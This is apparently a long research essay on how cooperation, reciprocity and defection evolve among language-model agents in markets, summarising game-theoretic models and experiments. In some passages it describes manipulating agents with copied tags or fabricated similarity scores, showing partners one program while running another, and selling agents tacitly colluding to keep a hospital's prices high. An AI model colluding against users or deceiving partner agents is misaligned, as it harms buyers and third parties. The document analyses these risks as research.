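Copies of one AI model are an obvious source of assortment. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues observe in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) that agents in strategic interactions often already run on the same model family, partly because users pick from the few most capable models. Agents may also share a design or overlapping training data, and models from different companies make similar errors and some similar strategic decisions.

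Assortment requires agents with the same strategy to meet more often than they would by chance, given how common they are. A model's popularity alone therefore leaves r at zero, and agents that share a model can still play different strategies. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, changing the system prompt was enough to turn accurate agents into careless ones.

A platform that keeps traffic in-house could produce assortment. Cooney and colleagues describe a biological parallel in which young animals have a fixed share of their interactions with nest-mates and the rest with anyone in the population. Suppose a share h of each agent's dealings are with agents from the same developer, and a share s of those partners are copies that use the same strategy. If all other partners are random with respect to strategy, then r = hs. A developer with 30 percent of its traffic in-house and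 half its agents still on the default strategy would have r = 0.15, three times the level tit-for-tat needs to get started.

An open market of many developers lowers r. If the hospital's purchasing agent moves from its developer's platform to a common exchange that pairs agents at random, h falls towards zero. At h = 0.05 and the same s, r is 0.025, too low for rare tit-for-tat agents to spread. Customisation also lowers r, by reducing s, though neither change makes any individual agent less cooperative.

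In-house traffic also gives little protection against a new entrant. Assortment hurts defectors by making them meet each other, but a developer with no platform of its own can avoid this by selling defecting agents that deal only on the open exchange. While these agents are rare, nearly all their partners there are cooperators, so their r is close to zero however much the established developers trade in-house.

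An allow-list names the agents that an operator's own agents may deal with. Allow-lists can close this gap if cooperative operators list each other and leave defectors to deal among themselves. *Repeated games with partner choice* shows that agents that leave bad partners have a similar effect. But an operator has to know whom to list, and a newcomer has no record.

### Tags and how defectors copy them

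An agent could instead look for a sign that a stranger is of its own kind. In the simplest scheme, cooperators carry an arbitrary visible tag, such as a phrase in their opening message, and help only agents that also carry it. Richard Dawkins illustrated the idea with an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. Two tagged cooperators earn 2 each, even if they meet only once, and an untagged defector gets nothing from them.

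Nothing ties the tag to the behaviour, so defectors can copy it. Suppose a share m of tag carriers are these counterfeiters. When tag carriers meet each other at random, a cooperator earns (1 − m)b − c on average and a counterfeiter earns (1 − m)b. The counterfeiter is ahead by c whatever m is, so tagged agents are back in the one-round donation game with random matching. If carrying a copied tag reduces a defector's payoff by k per encounter, counterfeiters earn less than cooperators only when k exceeds c. Cooperators can adopt a new tag, but defectors can copy that one as well.

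Repeated interaction limits the damage from copied tags. If agents use the tag only to decide whether to cooperate in the first round, and then play tit-for-tat, a defector with a copied tag gains only in the first round with each partner. The tag is then a useful supplement to reciprocity, because it helps agents avoid a first-round loss to defectors that haven't copied it.

An agent's model family name and its writing style are both ready-made tags. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) separates their effects in mixed groups of language models that exchange messages and succeed or fail as a team. The model-family labels made cooperation worse. Earlier work had found that language models acting as judges favour their own outputs, although researchers disagree about whether the models recognise their own writing or simply prefer familiar text. Either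 tag would be easy to fake. A developer that wants to exploit agents built on a popular model can also build its own agent on that model and instruct it to defect, so even a true label doesn't guarantee cooperation.

### Signals that depend on the strategy itself

A signal is harder to fake if it comes from how the agent makes the decision at hand. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that, before acting, see a single number, a noisy measure of how much their decision rules differ. Each agent cooperates if the number is at or below its own threshold and defects otherwise.

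One of their examples uses the payoffs of the running example with 1 added to each. Each agent sees a number equal to the distance between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If both agents set their threshold at 1, they always cooperate. If one lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect occasionally, the distance becomes 0.1. That agent then cooperates only when the random amount is below 0.8, so it defects 20 percent of the time, which raises its payoff by 0.2. But its partner also sees a greater distance and defects 10 percent of the time, which lowers the first agent's payoff by 0.3. An agent that always defects, with a threshold of 0, looks so different that its partner never cooperates. Neither agent gains by changing its threshold from 1, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium even though the two meet only once.

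The agents need a credible source for the number that measures how different they are. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a mediator, or evidence that the same code base generated both agents. They prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, this single number can support every cooperative outcome that full access to each other's code can.

Like tit-for-tat among defectors, similarity-based cooperation is hard to establish because it benefits an agent only if its partner is already using it. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −5. When each network simply learned the best reply to the other, all 26 runs ended in defection or very near it. In another set of runs, each network was first trained to do well both against a copy of itself and against randomly generated opponents.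 Of these 28 runs, 26 reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average score over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully at first but unlearned some of it during the later training.

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models respond to such signals without special training. Before a one-round prisoner's dilemma, they told nine models how similar their opponent was to them, from 0 to 100 percent. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given the score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0 percent to always cooperating at 100 percent, completing the switch somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent and not at all at 100.

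The six models' choices were broadly consistent with a simple calculation. If a similarity score of β means that the opponent will make the same choice with probability β and otherwise defect, cooperating earns βb − c on average and defecting earns 0. Cooperation therefore pays when βb > c, which is Hamilton's rule with β in place of r. In the game the researchers used, the threshold is one half, somewhat below the score at which the models switched fully to cooperation. Decision theorists have long disputed whether this reasoning is sound, because choosing to cooperate does not cause the opponent to do so. Whoever is right, selection favours agents that follow the rule if the score really predicts their partner's behaviour, and otherwise they lose to defectors.

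Several models were poor at telling meaningful similarity scores from meaningless ones. When the researchers said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only two of the five models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, treated it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. Models also overrated their resemblance to others. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, their answers differed so much that they almost always defected when given a similarity score based on agreement. When each model instead judged the similarity itself, by reading the other's answers and reasoning, the pairs achieved about 62 percent of the possible gain from cooperation.

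The models behind the second, better-looking figure were cooperating on weaker evidence. An agent that accepts any high score is relying on a tag, and GPT-5.4 mini shows how a partner could exploit that reliance without forging anything. A model that always defects, paired with one that cooperates at 80 percent similarity, gets the highest payoff in the game whenever the score is that high. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use fabricated scores to manipulate agents, and they advise against unverifiable signals in deployment.

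### Agents that read each other's code

An agent that can read the other agent's full code doesn't need a score. The oldest construction, which Oesterheld and colleagues trace to the 1980s, is a program that cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate in a single round and earn 2 each. If one developer changes its copy to defect, the programs no longer match, so the other copy also defects and both earn 0. A defector can't pass as a copy, because the comparison covers the whole program, including the code that decides whether to cooperate.

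The construction is brittle for the same reason. Even a harmless software update to one copy ends cooperation. More flexible programs work out what the opponent would do and, for example, cooperate if their own cooperation implies the opponent's. This requires agents that can understand code, which language models can do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, concluded that models could predict reciprocal cooperation from programs, including masked or obfuscated ones. They also had models write programs to play against each other. They told the models to maximise payoff and, in some cases, also to be cooperative or deceptive. The strategies depended on the instructions, so the ability to read code does not by itself make an agent cooperative.

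Commercial agents present harder problems. Oesterheld and colleagues note that full transparency is rare, and that a neural network would have to take in another network at least as large as itself. A developer that runs its agent on its own servers could also show partners one program and use another to make the decisions. Code is harder to fake than a tag only if someone can verify that the agent is actually running it.

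### Cooperation inside the group

Agents may also use these signals to cooperate only with agents from their own developer. Suppose every agent does this and matching is random. In each round, an agent earns 2 if its partner is from the same developer and 0 otherwise. With ten developers that have equal numbers of agents, the average is 0.2, a tenth of what agents would earn if they all cooperated. Assortment by developer raises this average only because agents meet outsiders less often.

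It also favors large developers. An agent whose developer has half the market averages 1 per round, and one whose developer has 5 percent averages 0.1. If users switch to whatever earns more, the largest developer grows regardless of the quality of its agents. The market could become fully cooperative because only one supplier is left. Kundu and colleagues warn that widespread similarity may amplify correlated failures, in which many agents make the same mistake at once.

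Two developers can begin to establish cooperation between developers if they agree to have their agents play tit-for-tat with outsiders and those agents deal with the same partners for long enough. If only one of the ten developers does this, it loses 1 in each relationship with an outsider and gets nothing back. If two do it, each loses 1 in the 80 percent of relationships that involve the other eight but gains 20 in the 10 percent that involve its new ally. Each ally's average rises from 2 to 3.2 per relationship, while the developers that still defect on all outsiders get 2.6.

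Experiments also suggest that agents needn't treat the developer's name as decisive. Kundu and colleagues cite Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), who found that language models' cooperation varied with whether they expected the other agent to reason as they did, not with whether it was the same model.

The donation game counts only the two players' payoffs, but their cooperation sometimes harms a third party. Suppose several suppliers use selling agents from one developer to bid for a hospital's order. Each agent would win by undercutting the others, but if each expects the others to reason as it does, they may all keep their prices high. This counts as cooperation by the definitions used here, and the hospital pays more. Kundu and colleagues identify such collusion against users or third parties as a risk of similarity signals. A signal that helps purchasing agents share honest reports about suppliers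 could also help the suppliers' agents keep prices high.

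## How agents from different developers play, and which ones spread

The strategies that take over a market depend partly on which ones developers release. Researchers have begun to measure this by having language models play repeated games or write strategies for them. For a long game against a single partner, a model usually writes a strategy close to tit-for-tat, unless the prompt asks for aggression. In groups and shorter games, its behaviour is less consistent, and the instructions often matter as much as the developer.

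### Strategies written in advance

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) designed the protocol that two later studies extend. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in words, and GPT-4o then turned each description into a Python program. Earlier work had found that models choosing one move at a time often miss simple patterns, such as a partner copying their moves. Users can also inspect a written strategy before they deploy it.

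Each model wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral) under three prompting styles. The default prompt described the game directly, and the "refine" prompt also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. The "prose" prompt disguised the game as a real situation, such as a negotiation over trade protocols. The programs then played matches of 1,000 rounds. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points a round and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner 0. This poses the same dilemma as a donation game, except that the gain from defecting depends on the partner's move. It is 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

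Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each developer's model coded its own strategies, so a difference between developers could reflect coding skill as well as strategy. To rule this out, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used GPT-5.4 Mini to code all the strategies of four Chinese laboratories' models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1.

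The most telling figures are the cooperation rates when an aggressive strategy meets a cooperative one. These are for the default prompt, in games without errors:

| Model | How often aggressive strategies cooperated | How often their cooperative partners did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 63.0% |
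| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.1% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.3% | 29.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.0% | 33.4% |

Unconditional cooperators would score 100 percent in the right-hand column. For six of the nine models, the cooperative strategies instead matched their partners' rate plus 0.1 percent, which is one round in 1,000. Tit-for-tat would do exactly this, since it returns every move and gives away only its opening one. The payoffs fit too. Qwen3-Max's cooperative strategies averaged 0.999 against its aggressive ones, which averaged 1.004, just as tit-for-tat and a pure defector would. (A strategy that stops cooperating for good after one defection would score the same against partners that never cooperate.)

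GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 Pro were more forgiving, and GLM-5.1 slightly so. Their cooperative strategies cooperated between 1 and 11 percentage points more often than the aggressive partners they faced. Defectors would need much more forgiveness than that to outscore cooperators. If a strategy forgives each defection with probability q, a defector averages 1 + 4q points against it, which exceeds the 3 points from mutual cooperation only when q is above one half. DeepSeek's aggressive strategies averaged 2.10 points against its cooperative ones, which averaged 3.00 against each other. In all 24 combinations of model and prompt in the two newer studies, aggressive strategies earned less against cooperative ones than cooperative ones earned against each other, so a rare aggressive agent could not have spread among cooperative ones.

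Many of the aggressive strategies are also conditional. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies never cooperated with each other, but they cooperated in 30 percent of rounds with cooperative partners, and both sides averaged about 1.9. This would happen if 60 percent of them were suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies, and the rest always defected. Suspicious and ordinary tit-for-tat take turns defecting, so each cooperates half the time and averages 2.5, and 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.9. Kimi K2.5's figures fit the same mixture. A lone cooperative newcomer can easily invade a population of such agents, because it averages 1.9 against them while they earn 1 against each other.

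### Which attitudes selection favours

To see which attitudes would spread, all three studies used populations of twelve agents. Each agent had an attitude and drew a strategy with that attitude for every match. After all the agents had played each other, the program copied one, with a probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaced an agent chosen at random. This continued until only one attitude was left. Willis and colleagues ran each condition 100 times and Zúñiga Bolívar 500 times.

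Some populations began with four agents of each attitude and others with eight aggressive agents and two of each other kind. In half of the conditions, every move had a 10 percent chance of flipping by mistake. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive agents, under the default prompt:

| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | 4 of 12, with errors | 8 of 12 aggressive at the start | 8 of 12, with errors |
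|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 42 | 37 | 75 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 | 44 | 19 | 77 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 28 | 17 | 59 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 | 35 | 45 | 72 |
| Chance alone | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Without errors, selection works against aggression in every row, even when aggressive agents start with a two-thirds majority, because reciprocators earn more from the start. With four reciprocators among twelve Qwen3-Max agents, each reciprocator earns about 3 × 3 + 8 × 1 = 17 points a round from its eleven partners, and each aggressive agent earns about 7 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 11. Aggression still wins 19 percent of the time, but only because chance has a large effect in a group of twelve. The matches also last a thousand rounds with the same partner,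 which is close to the best case for reciprocity.

Errors undo most of this advantage. They raised the aggressive share in all 24 combinations when the three attitudes started with equal shares, although the models wrote separate strategies for the games with errors. The payoffs in the original study may partly explain this. With a 10 percent error rate, two tit-for-tat agents average 2.25 points a round, and two unconditional cooperators average 2.89. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 2.62 with each other, so they forgave some errors but not all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's averaged 2.07, less than tit-for-tat. Willis and colleagues also suggest that errors can hide mild exploitation, because a partner can't be sure that a defection was deliberate.

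Zúñiga Bolívar reports that the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. (The count was 9 in the first version of the study, which had two incomplete sets of strategies.) The count for the Chinese models was 6 of 12, but the gap probably doesn't reflect a real difference between the two groups of countries. Cooperative and neutral strategies behave almost identically, so luck largely decides which of them wins. When DeepSeek V4 rewrote the code for a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies, their count rose from 6 to 9, while the aggressive share moved by at most 4 points. On the default prompt, that share averages 5 percent for both groups.

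Differences between individual models are better supported. Four of the six pairs of Chinese models differed significantly, with Kimi and Qwen more resistant to aggression than DeepSeek and GLM. This comparison includes only one model per laboratory, so it can't separate the laboratory's effect from the model's, although Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the laboratory sets a model's cooperative tendency. Google's two models also differed, at 2 and 14 percent.

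The prompt can matter more than the model. In runs that started with eight aggressive agents and had no errors, aggression won 12 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6's default strategies and 59 percent after Claude had criticised and revised them. That 47-point gap is larger than the gap between the models most and least resistant to aggression, among the eight tested on the default prompt. A hospital therefore can't predict much about how its partner will play if it knows only which company built the partner's model.

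The 59 percent is also less alarming than it looks, because revision made Claude's aggressive strategies much more cooperative. The revised strategies earned 2.43 points a round when playing each other, up from 1.00, so although they spread more easily, a population made up of them loses far less.

### When nobody can single out a defector

The populations of twelve each contained one model's strategies. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* put three developers' models into one population of 512. It used group games instead of games between pairs, and the results were much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies under either a selfish or a collective attitude. In one of the games, the program doubled all contributions to a common fund and divided them equally among the group. Agents saw only how many others had contributed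 in the previous round, so they could not refuse to cooperate only with those who hadn't.

In groups of 64, selfish agents came to dominate all three games in the study. In the common-fund game, selfish GPT-5.4 Mini agents ended up as 65 percent of the population, and the groups achieved 4 percent of the possible gain. In groups of four, these agents made up 9 percent, and the groups achieved 65 percent of the gain. The study attributes the better result to small groups that by chance consist entirely of collective agents, which do so well that others copy them.

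GPT-5.4 Mini had looked like one of the safest models in the two-player games. A likely explanation is that its aggressive strategies almost never cooperate, which hurts them in two-player games but helps them in large anonymous groups. A single reciprocator stops helping them after one round, so they earned less than half as much as the model's cooperative strategies. In a large anonymous group, players cannot withhold help from one defector without withholding it from everyone, and the most uncompromising free-riders do best.

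The same study offers some evidence that too much cooperation can be dangerous. In one of its games, everyone gets a bonus if at least half the group contributes, and further contributions are wasted. The collective strategies often kept contributing well beyond that point. An agent could then defect and keep its contribution without risking the bonus. The researchers think this makes such a population easier for selfish strategies to invade.

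### Cooperating out of habit

An agent may cooperate without responding to incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a game where six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. The group does best when each player contributes nothing if p is below one half, and exactly 20 units in total if p is above it.

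Four of the models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) paid about 20 units at every positive level of risk. All except GPT-5.6 Luna paid about as much when the risk was zero and the money protected nothing. The fifth, Grok 4.20, paid 37. Removing phrases such as "climate account" from the prompt made little difference. When the models were also told that only their own final cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid about 1 unit or less at zero risk and Qwen3-235B paid 5, but Grok 4.20 still paid 37.

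Each model also played with five scripted players that never paid anything, so the group could not reach the target. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna paid about 8 units before they stopped. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 paid about 30 of their 40 units, including more than 11 after the earlier rounds had shown that the target was impossible, which is close to unconditional cooperation. Yet Qwen3-235B also tended to pay nothing in the last round, even when its payment would have saved the group.

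In groups that mixed models, that last-round lapse often made the whole group miss the target. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents reached the target every time, but groups of five with one Qwen3-235B agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because players that each contribute exactly their share leave no margin for a shortfall.

Which model selection then favours depends on population size. At any one table, whoever contributes less earns more than the others, whether or not the group succeeds. In a population of six agents, selection therefore favoured Qwen3-235B. At p = 0.9, the resulting populations reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed tables, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, because agents were no longer competing only with the players they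 had just helped or harmed. The favoured model changed at a population of seven or eight. In Hilbe and colleagues' theory, small populations similarly favour rivals and large ones favour partners.

### What higher stakes do

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) found that agents cooperated more when the stakes were higher. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played 1,800 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in five languages, with each agent given a cooperative or a selfish personality. The researchers then labeled each agent's strategy using a classifier trained on artificial games. Among the agents it could label with confidence, 29 percent were unconditional cooperators, 26 percent were defectors, 24 percent played win-stay, lose-shift and 21 percent played tit-for-tat.

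The figure for unconditional cooperators may be too high. If an agent's partner never defects, nobody can tell how the agent would have responded to a defection. About a quarter of the confidently labelled agents fitted more than one strategy, and the classifier counted them once under each.

Raising every penalty from a tenth to ten times its normal size cut the share of defectors among the language models from 39 to 18 percent. In an evolutionary model of 100 agents with the same payoffs, the share rose from 38 to 97 percent. The researchers suggest that training for helpfulness and human examples in the training data push language models towards cooperation when more is at stake.

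The two results are compatible because the experiment measures how language models choose, while the evolutionary model calculates which choices would last if users kept switching to whatever earned more. Multiplying all payoffs by ten doesn't change the best reply to any strategy, but it strengthens selection in the evolutionary model, where the chance of copying another agent depends on how much more that agent earns. At low stakes, copying is closer to random and all four strategies survive. Unconditional cooperation made up 23 to 32 percent of the language models' play at every level of stakes, but unconditional cooperators were less than 3 percent of the evolutionary model's population at normal stakes and above. High-stakes markets might start with more cooperative agents but lose them faster.

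A repeat with three small open-weight models, in games of 30 rounds, found more reciprocity. Tit-for-tat accounted for 42 percent of play and defection for 18 percent. Cooperation again rose with the stakes at first, but it levelled off or fell when penalties reached 100 or 1,000 times the normal size. The language of the prompt affected strategy more than the choice of model did, so an operator could change an agent's strategy by translating its instructions. Defectors made up 34 percent of agents with Arabic prompts and 10 percent of those with Vietnamese prompts, while their share ranged from 13 to 27 percent across the three models.

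### Selection over generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025) describes an older experiment, the best known on selection among developers' models. Twelve copies of one model played a game in which each donor decided how much of its resources to give away and the recipient received double that amount. Donors could see how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, and to whom, so they could practise indirect reciprocity. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

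Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents and showed no clear trend among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents. Claude agents were more generous from the start. The survivors were increasingly the more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run, compared with two of the best GPT-4o run. This suggests that Claude agents withheld help from free-riders often enough for generous agents to do better. Results varied considerably from run to run for Claude and Gemini. All three models are now several releases old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

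The experiment also can't fully separate the effects of selection from the effects of models rewriting strategies. New agents read old strategies and write their own versions. If a model tends to make each version a little more generous, generosity will rise even if it gives agents no advantage. Pilgrim and colleagues controlled for this in their simulated market for arithmetic answers by replacing agents at random, and accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent in 25 rounds. Ten runs were too few to rule out chance, but the rise is large enough that an experiment on cooperation needs the same control.

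Their lineages also show how quickly selection can make a population uniform. In the market that charged for output, an average of two of the twenty agents went bankrupt each round. In eight of ten runs, all twenty agents were descended from a single founder after 25 rounds. This never happened when replacement was random.

### Too forgiving or too ready to defect

Language models look easy to exploit in some of these results and prone to defect in others. Much of the difference comes from the goals researchers gave the models. Tewolde and colleagues told their models to maximise their own points, so the recent models that defected in one-round dilemmas were following instructions. In the collective-risk game, the basic prompt gave the player no goal, and most models contributed their share even when it was pointless. Several stopped when told that only their own cash mattered. Developers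 and users of commercial agents will give them goals, so behaviour that appears only without a goal may not persist in deployment.

Repetition explains much of the rest, as it did for Tewolde and colleagues' models. Strategies written for 1,000 rounds with one partner are mostly reciprocal and hard to exploit. In groups, where an agent can't respond to each partner separately, the same developers' models are more likely either to keep giving to free-riders or to let selfish agents take over.

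Model generation also matters, but its effect is not consistent. GPT-4o was the only model that still cooperated in Tewolde and colleagues' one-round games, yet it defected more than Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large in the ten-round games. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies gave aggressive partners 11 points more cooperation than they received, while those of its successor, GPT-5.4 Mini, gave almost no more than they received. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the same results when the three attitudes started in equal proportions and no agent made errors.

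How a model takes part also matters. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models choose moves round by round on a network, with each move applying to all of an agent's neighbours. The models cooperated at very different rates. The researchers studied Llama 4 more closely because its average cooperation was closest to that of people in the same experiment, but its agents did not respond to their neighbours as people did. On a regular grid, agents that had just defected even showed the opposite pattern to people.

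Llama 4's agents were also more alike than people. On the grid, their individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.17 for human players. A market made up largely of copies of one model may therefore be less varied than a human market of the same size, with fewer new strategies for selection to act on until the developer releases an update.

### From games to markets

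Reciprocity is most likely to fail through indirect invasion, in which a forgiving strategy drifts to dominance among reciprocators and defectors then invade. None of the selection experiments tests this. In the populations of twelve, an attitude that dies out never returns, and a run ends as soon as one attitude is left. If a forgiving strategy took over, the run would end and count as a win for cooperation before any defectors could arrive.

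In the 512-agent study, lost attitudes can return through occasional random changes. But the study includes only two attitudes and three models, and nobody can write a new strategy in response to the existing ones, as a developer that wanted to exploit its competitors' agents would. The finding that rare aggressive strategies could not invade applies only to strategies that models wrote without knowing which opponents they would face.

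The researchers also chose to ask for aggressive strategies a third of the time. In a market, operators would make that choice, and nobody knows how often they would make the same request. Prompts affect the results so much that this share could matter more than any difference between laboratories. Zúñiga Bolívar names populations that mix agents from different developers as an open question for the two-player game. Researchers did mix them in the collective-risk game, and a group's success depended heavily on the combination.

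The effect of the models' familiarity with the game is harder to judge. The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat appear in many textbooks, and Willis and colleagues found that models recognised the game even when the prompt disguised it as a negotiation. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), the longer version of Vallinder and Hughes's paper, adds that a game may be common in one model's training data and rare in another's, which would distort comparisons between developers. Recognising the game could be useful in practice if agents also notice when a real exchange has the same structure. But the hospital's purchasing agent would have to notice this in a stream of invoices and delivery notes, without a payoff table or a guarantee of 999 more rounds.

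## Turnover and the choice to stay or leave

The agents in those matches were guaranteed to play each other a thousand times. Commercial agents have no such guarantee, because an operator may replace one of them, or one may decide to deal with someone else. Replacement only shortens relationships, but the freedom to leave changes the game, because it lets defectors avoid punishment as well as letting cooperators get away from them.

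### When operators replace agents

Suppose that in each round operators replace a share μ of all agents, chosen at random, and that a new agent doesn't take over its predecessor's relationships. Let δ cover every other reason for a relationship to end. The same two agents then play again only if nothing else separates them and both survive, so the effective continuation probability is

δ(1 − μ)².

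Tit-for-tat resists a lone defector as long as δ multiplied by the probability that both agents stay for the next round exceeds c/b. In the running example (b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9), this holds until each agent's chance of leaving reaches about 39 percent per round. If cooperation creates less value, with b = 1.2, the limit falls to about 4 percent.

Resisting a lone defector is a weak test, though. The other thresholds for b = 3 deteriorate much sooner:

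| Agents replaced per round | Effective continuation probability | Average length in rounds | Share tit-for-tat needs to outearn defectors | Share of unconditional cooperators that lets defectors in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 10 | 6% | 63% |
| 5% | 0.81 | 5.3 | 12% | 59% |
| 10% | 0.73 | 3.7 | 19% | 54% |
| 20% | 0.58 | 2.4 | 37% | 42% |
| 30% | 0.44 | 1.8 | 63% | 24% |

Tkadlec and colleagues found that some random switching of strategies helps reciprocity, because it keeps introducing defectors, which make checking worthwhile. If turnover also ends relationships, that drawback has to be weighed against the benefit.

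The formula assumes that nobody knows when a replacement will come, but developers often announce when they will retire a model. A scheduled replacement damages cooperation more than an unannounced one, because if both agents know which round is their last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, since nothing they do there can affect the last one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

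### Defect, leave and repeat

*Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2009) models relationships that either player can end after any round. After a separation, both players meet random new partners who know nothing about them. The motivating examples are workers who shirk, quit and find another employer, and borrowers who default and move to another city.

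Suppose every purchasing agent plays tit-for-tat and a defector arrives. It defects against its first partner, leaves before the partner can retaliate, and does the same to the next. It earns 3 in every round, while everyone else earns 2. If it had to stay with one partner, it would earn 3 once and nothing afterwards. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara prove that a population in which everyone cooperates in the first round of each relationship is never an equilibrium. Making relationships longer doesn't help, because the defector never stays for the second round.

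### Starting slowly

An agent no longer benefits from defecting and leaving if a new relationship is worth less than an established one. For example, agents might defect for the first k rounds with any new partner, cooperate after that, and leave a partner that departs from this pattern. Economists call the opening rounds a trust-building phase, although the trust comes from both agents staying.

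An agent that cheats when cooperation begins saves c once. It then has to sit through k opening rounds with somebody new, earning nothing, when it could have earned b − c in each of those rounds for as long as the old relationship lasted. Cheating brings no gain if

(b − c)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) ≥ c.

Adding b − c to both sides gives

(b − c)(1 + δ + … + δᵏ) ≥ b.

This assumes that partners leave only when somebody breaks the pattern, apart from the chance endings already counted in δ. In the running example, one opening round makes the left side 3.8, which is above 3. With b = 1.2 and c = 1, seven rounds give 1.14, just short of 1.2, and eight give 1.23.

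Nobody helps anybody during the opening rounds, so average earnings per round fall from b − c to (b − c)δᵏ. The loss is 10 percent when one opening round is enough and 57 percent when eight are needed.

Turnover makes openings more frequent and also requires them to be longer. At b = 1.2, replacing 2 percent of agents per round raises the minimum opening from eight rounds to eleven, and replacing 3 percent raises it to fifteen. Beyond about 4 percent, no opening is long enough. As k grows, the condition approaches δ > c/b, the same condition as for tit-for-tat in fixed pairs, so a slow start can't make reciprocity work in relationships that are too short for it anyway.

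A delay in finding a new partner deters cheating in much the same way. Economists have used unemployment as the deterrent in models of this kind, and in the running example a cheat loses exactly as much from an idle round as from an opening round. An exchange that instantly matches software agents removes this deterrent.

However, software may have an advantage because a purchasing agent, for example, might deal with thousands of others at once. These models allow each agent only one partner at a time, so leaving one makes room for the next. An agent with capacity to spare could have dealt with the next partner anyway, so cheating a tit-for-tat partner brings in 3 and forgoes 20. *Repeated games with partner choice* suggests that allowing several partners might strengthen partner choice, because cooperators could keep many partners and defectors might end up with none.

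### Why the opening may last too long

One opening round is enough in the running example, but a population may settle on more. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies agents that each follow a fixed sequence of moves, such as defecting twice and then always cooperating. When two partners' moves differ, both restart their sequences. As the sequences available to agents get longer, universal defection disappears under replicator dynamics. But agents tend to settle on a longer "hazing period" of initial defection than the best sequence requires, because a wider range of starting populations leads to the longer period.

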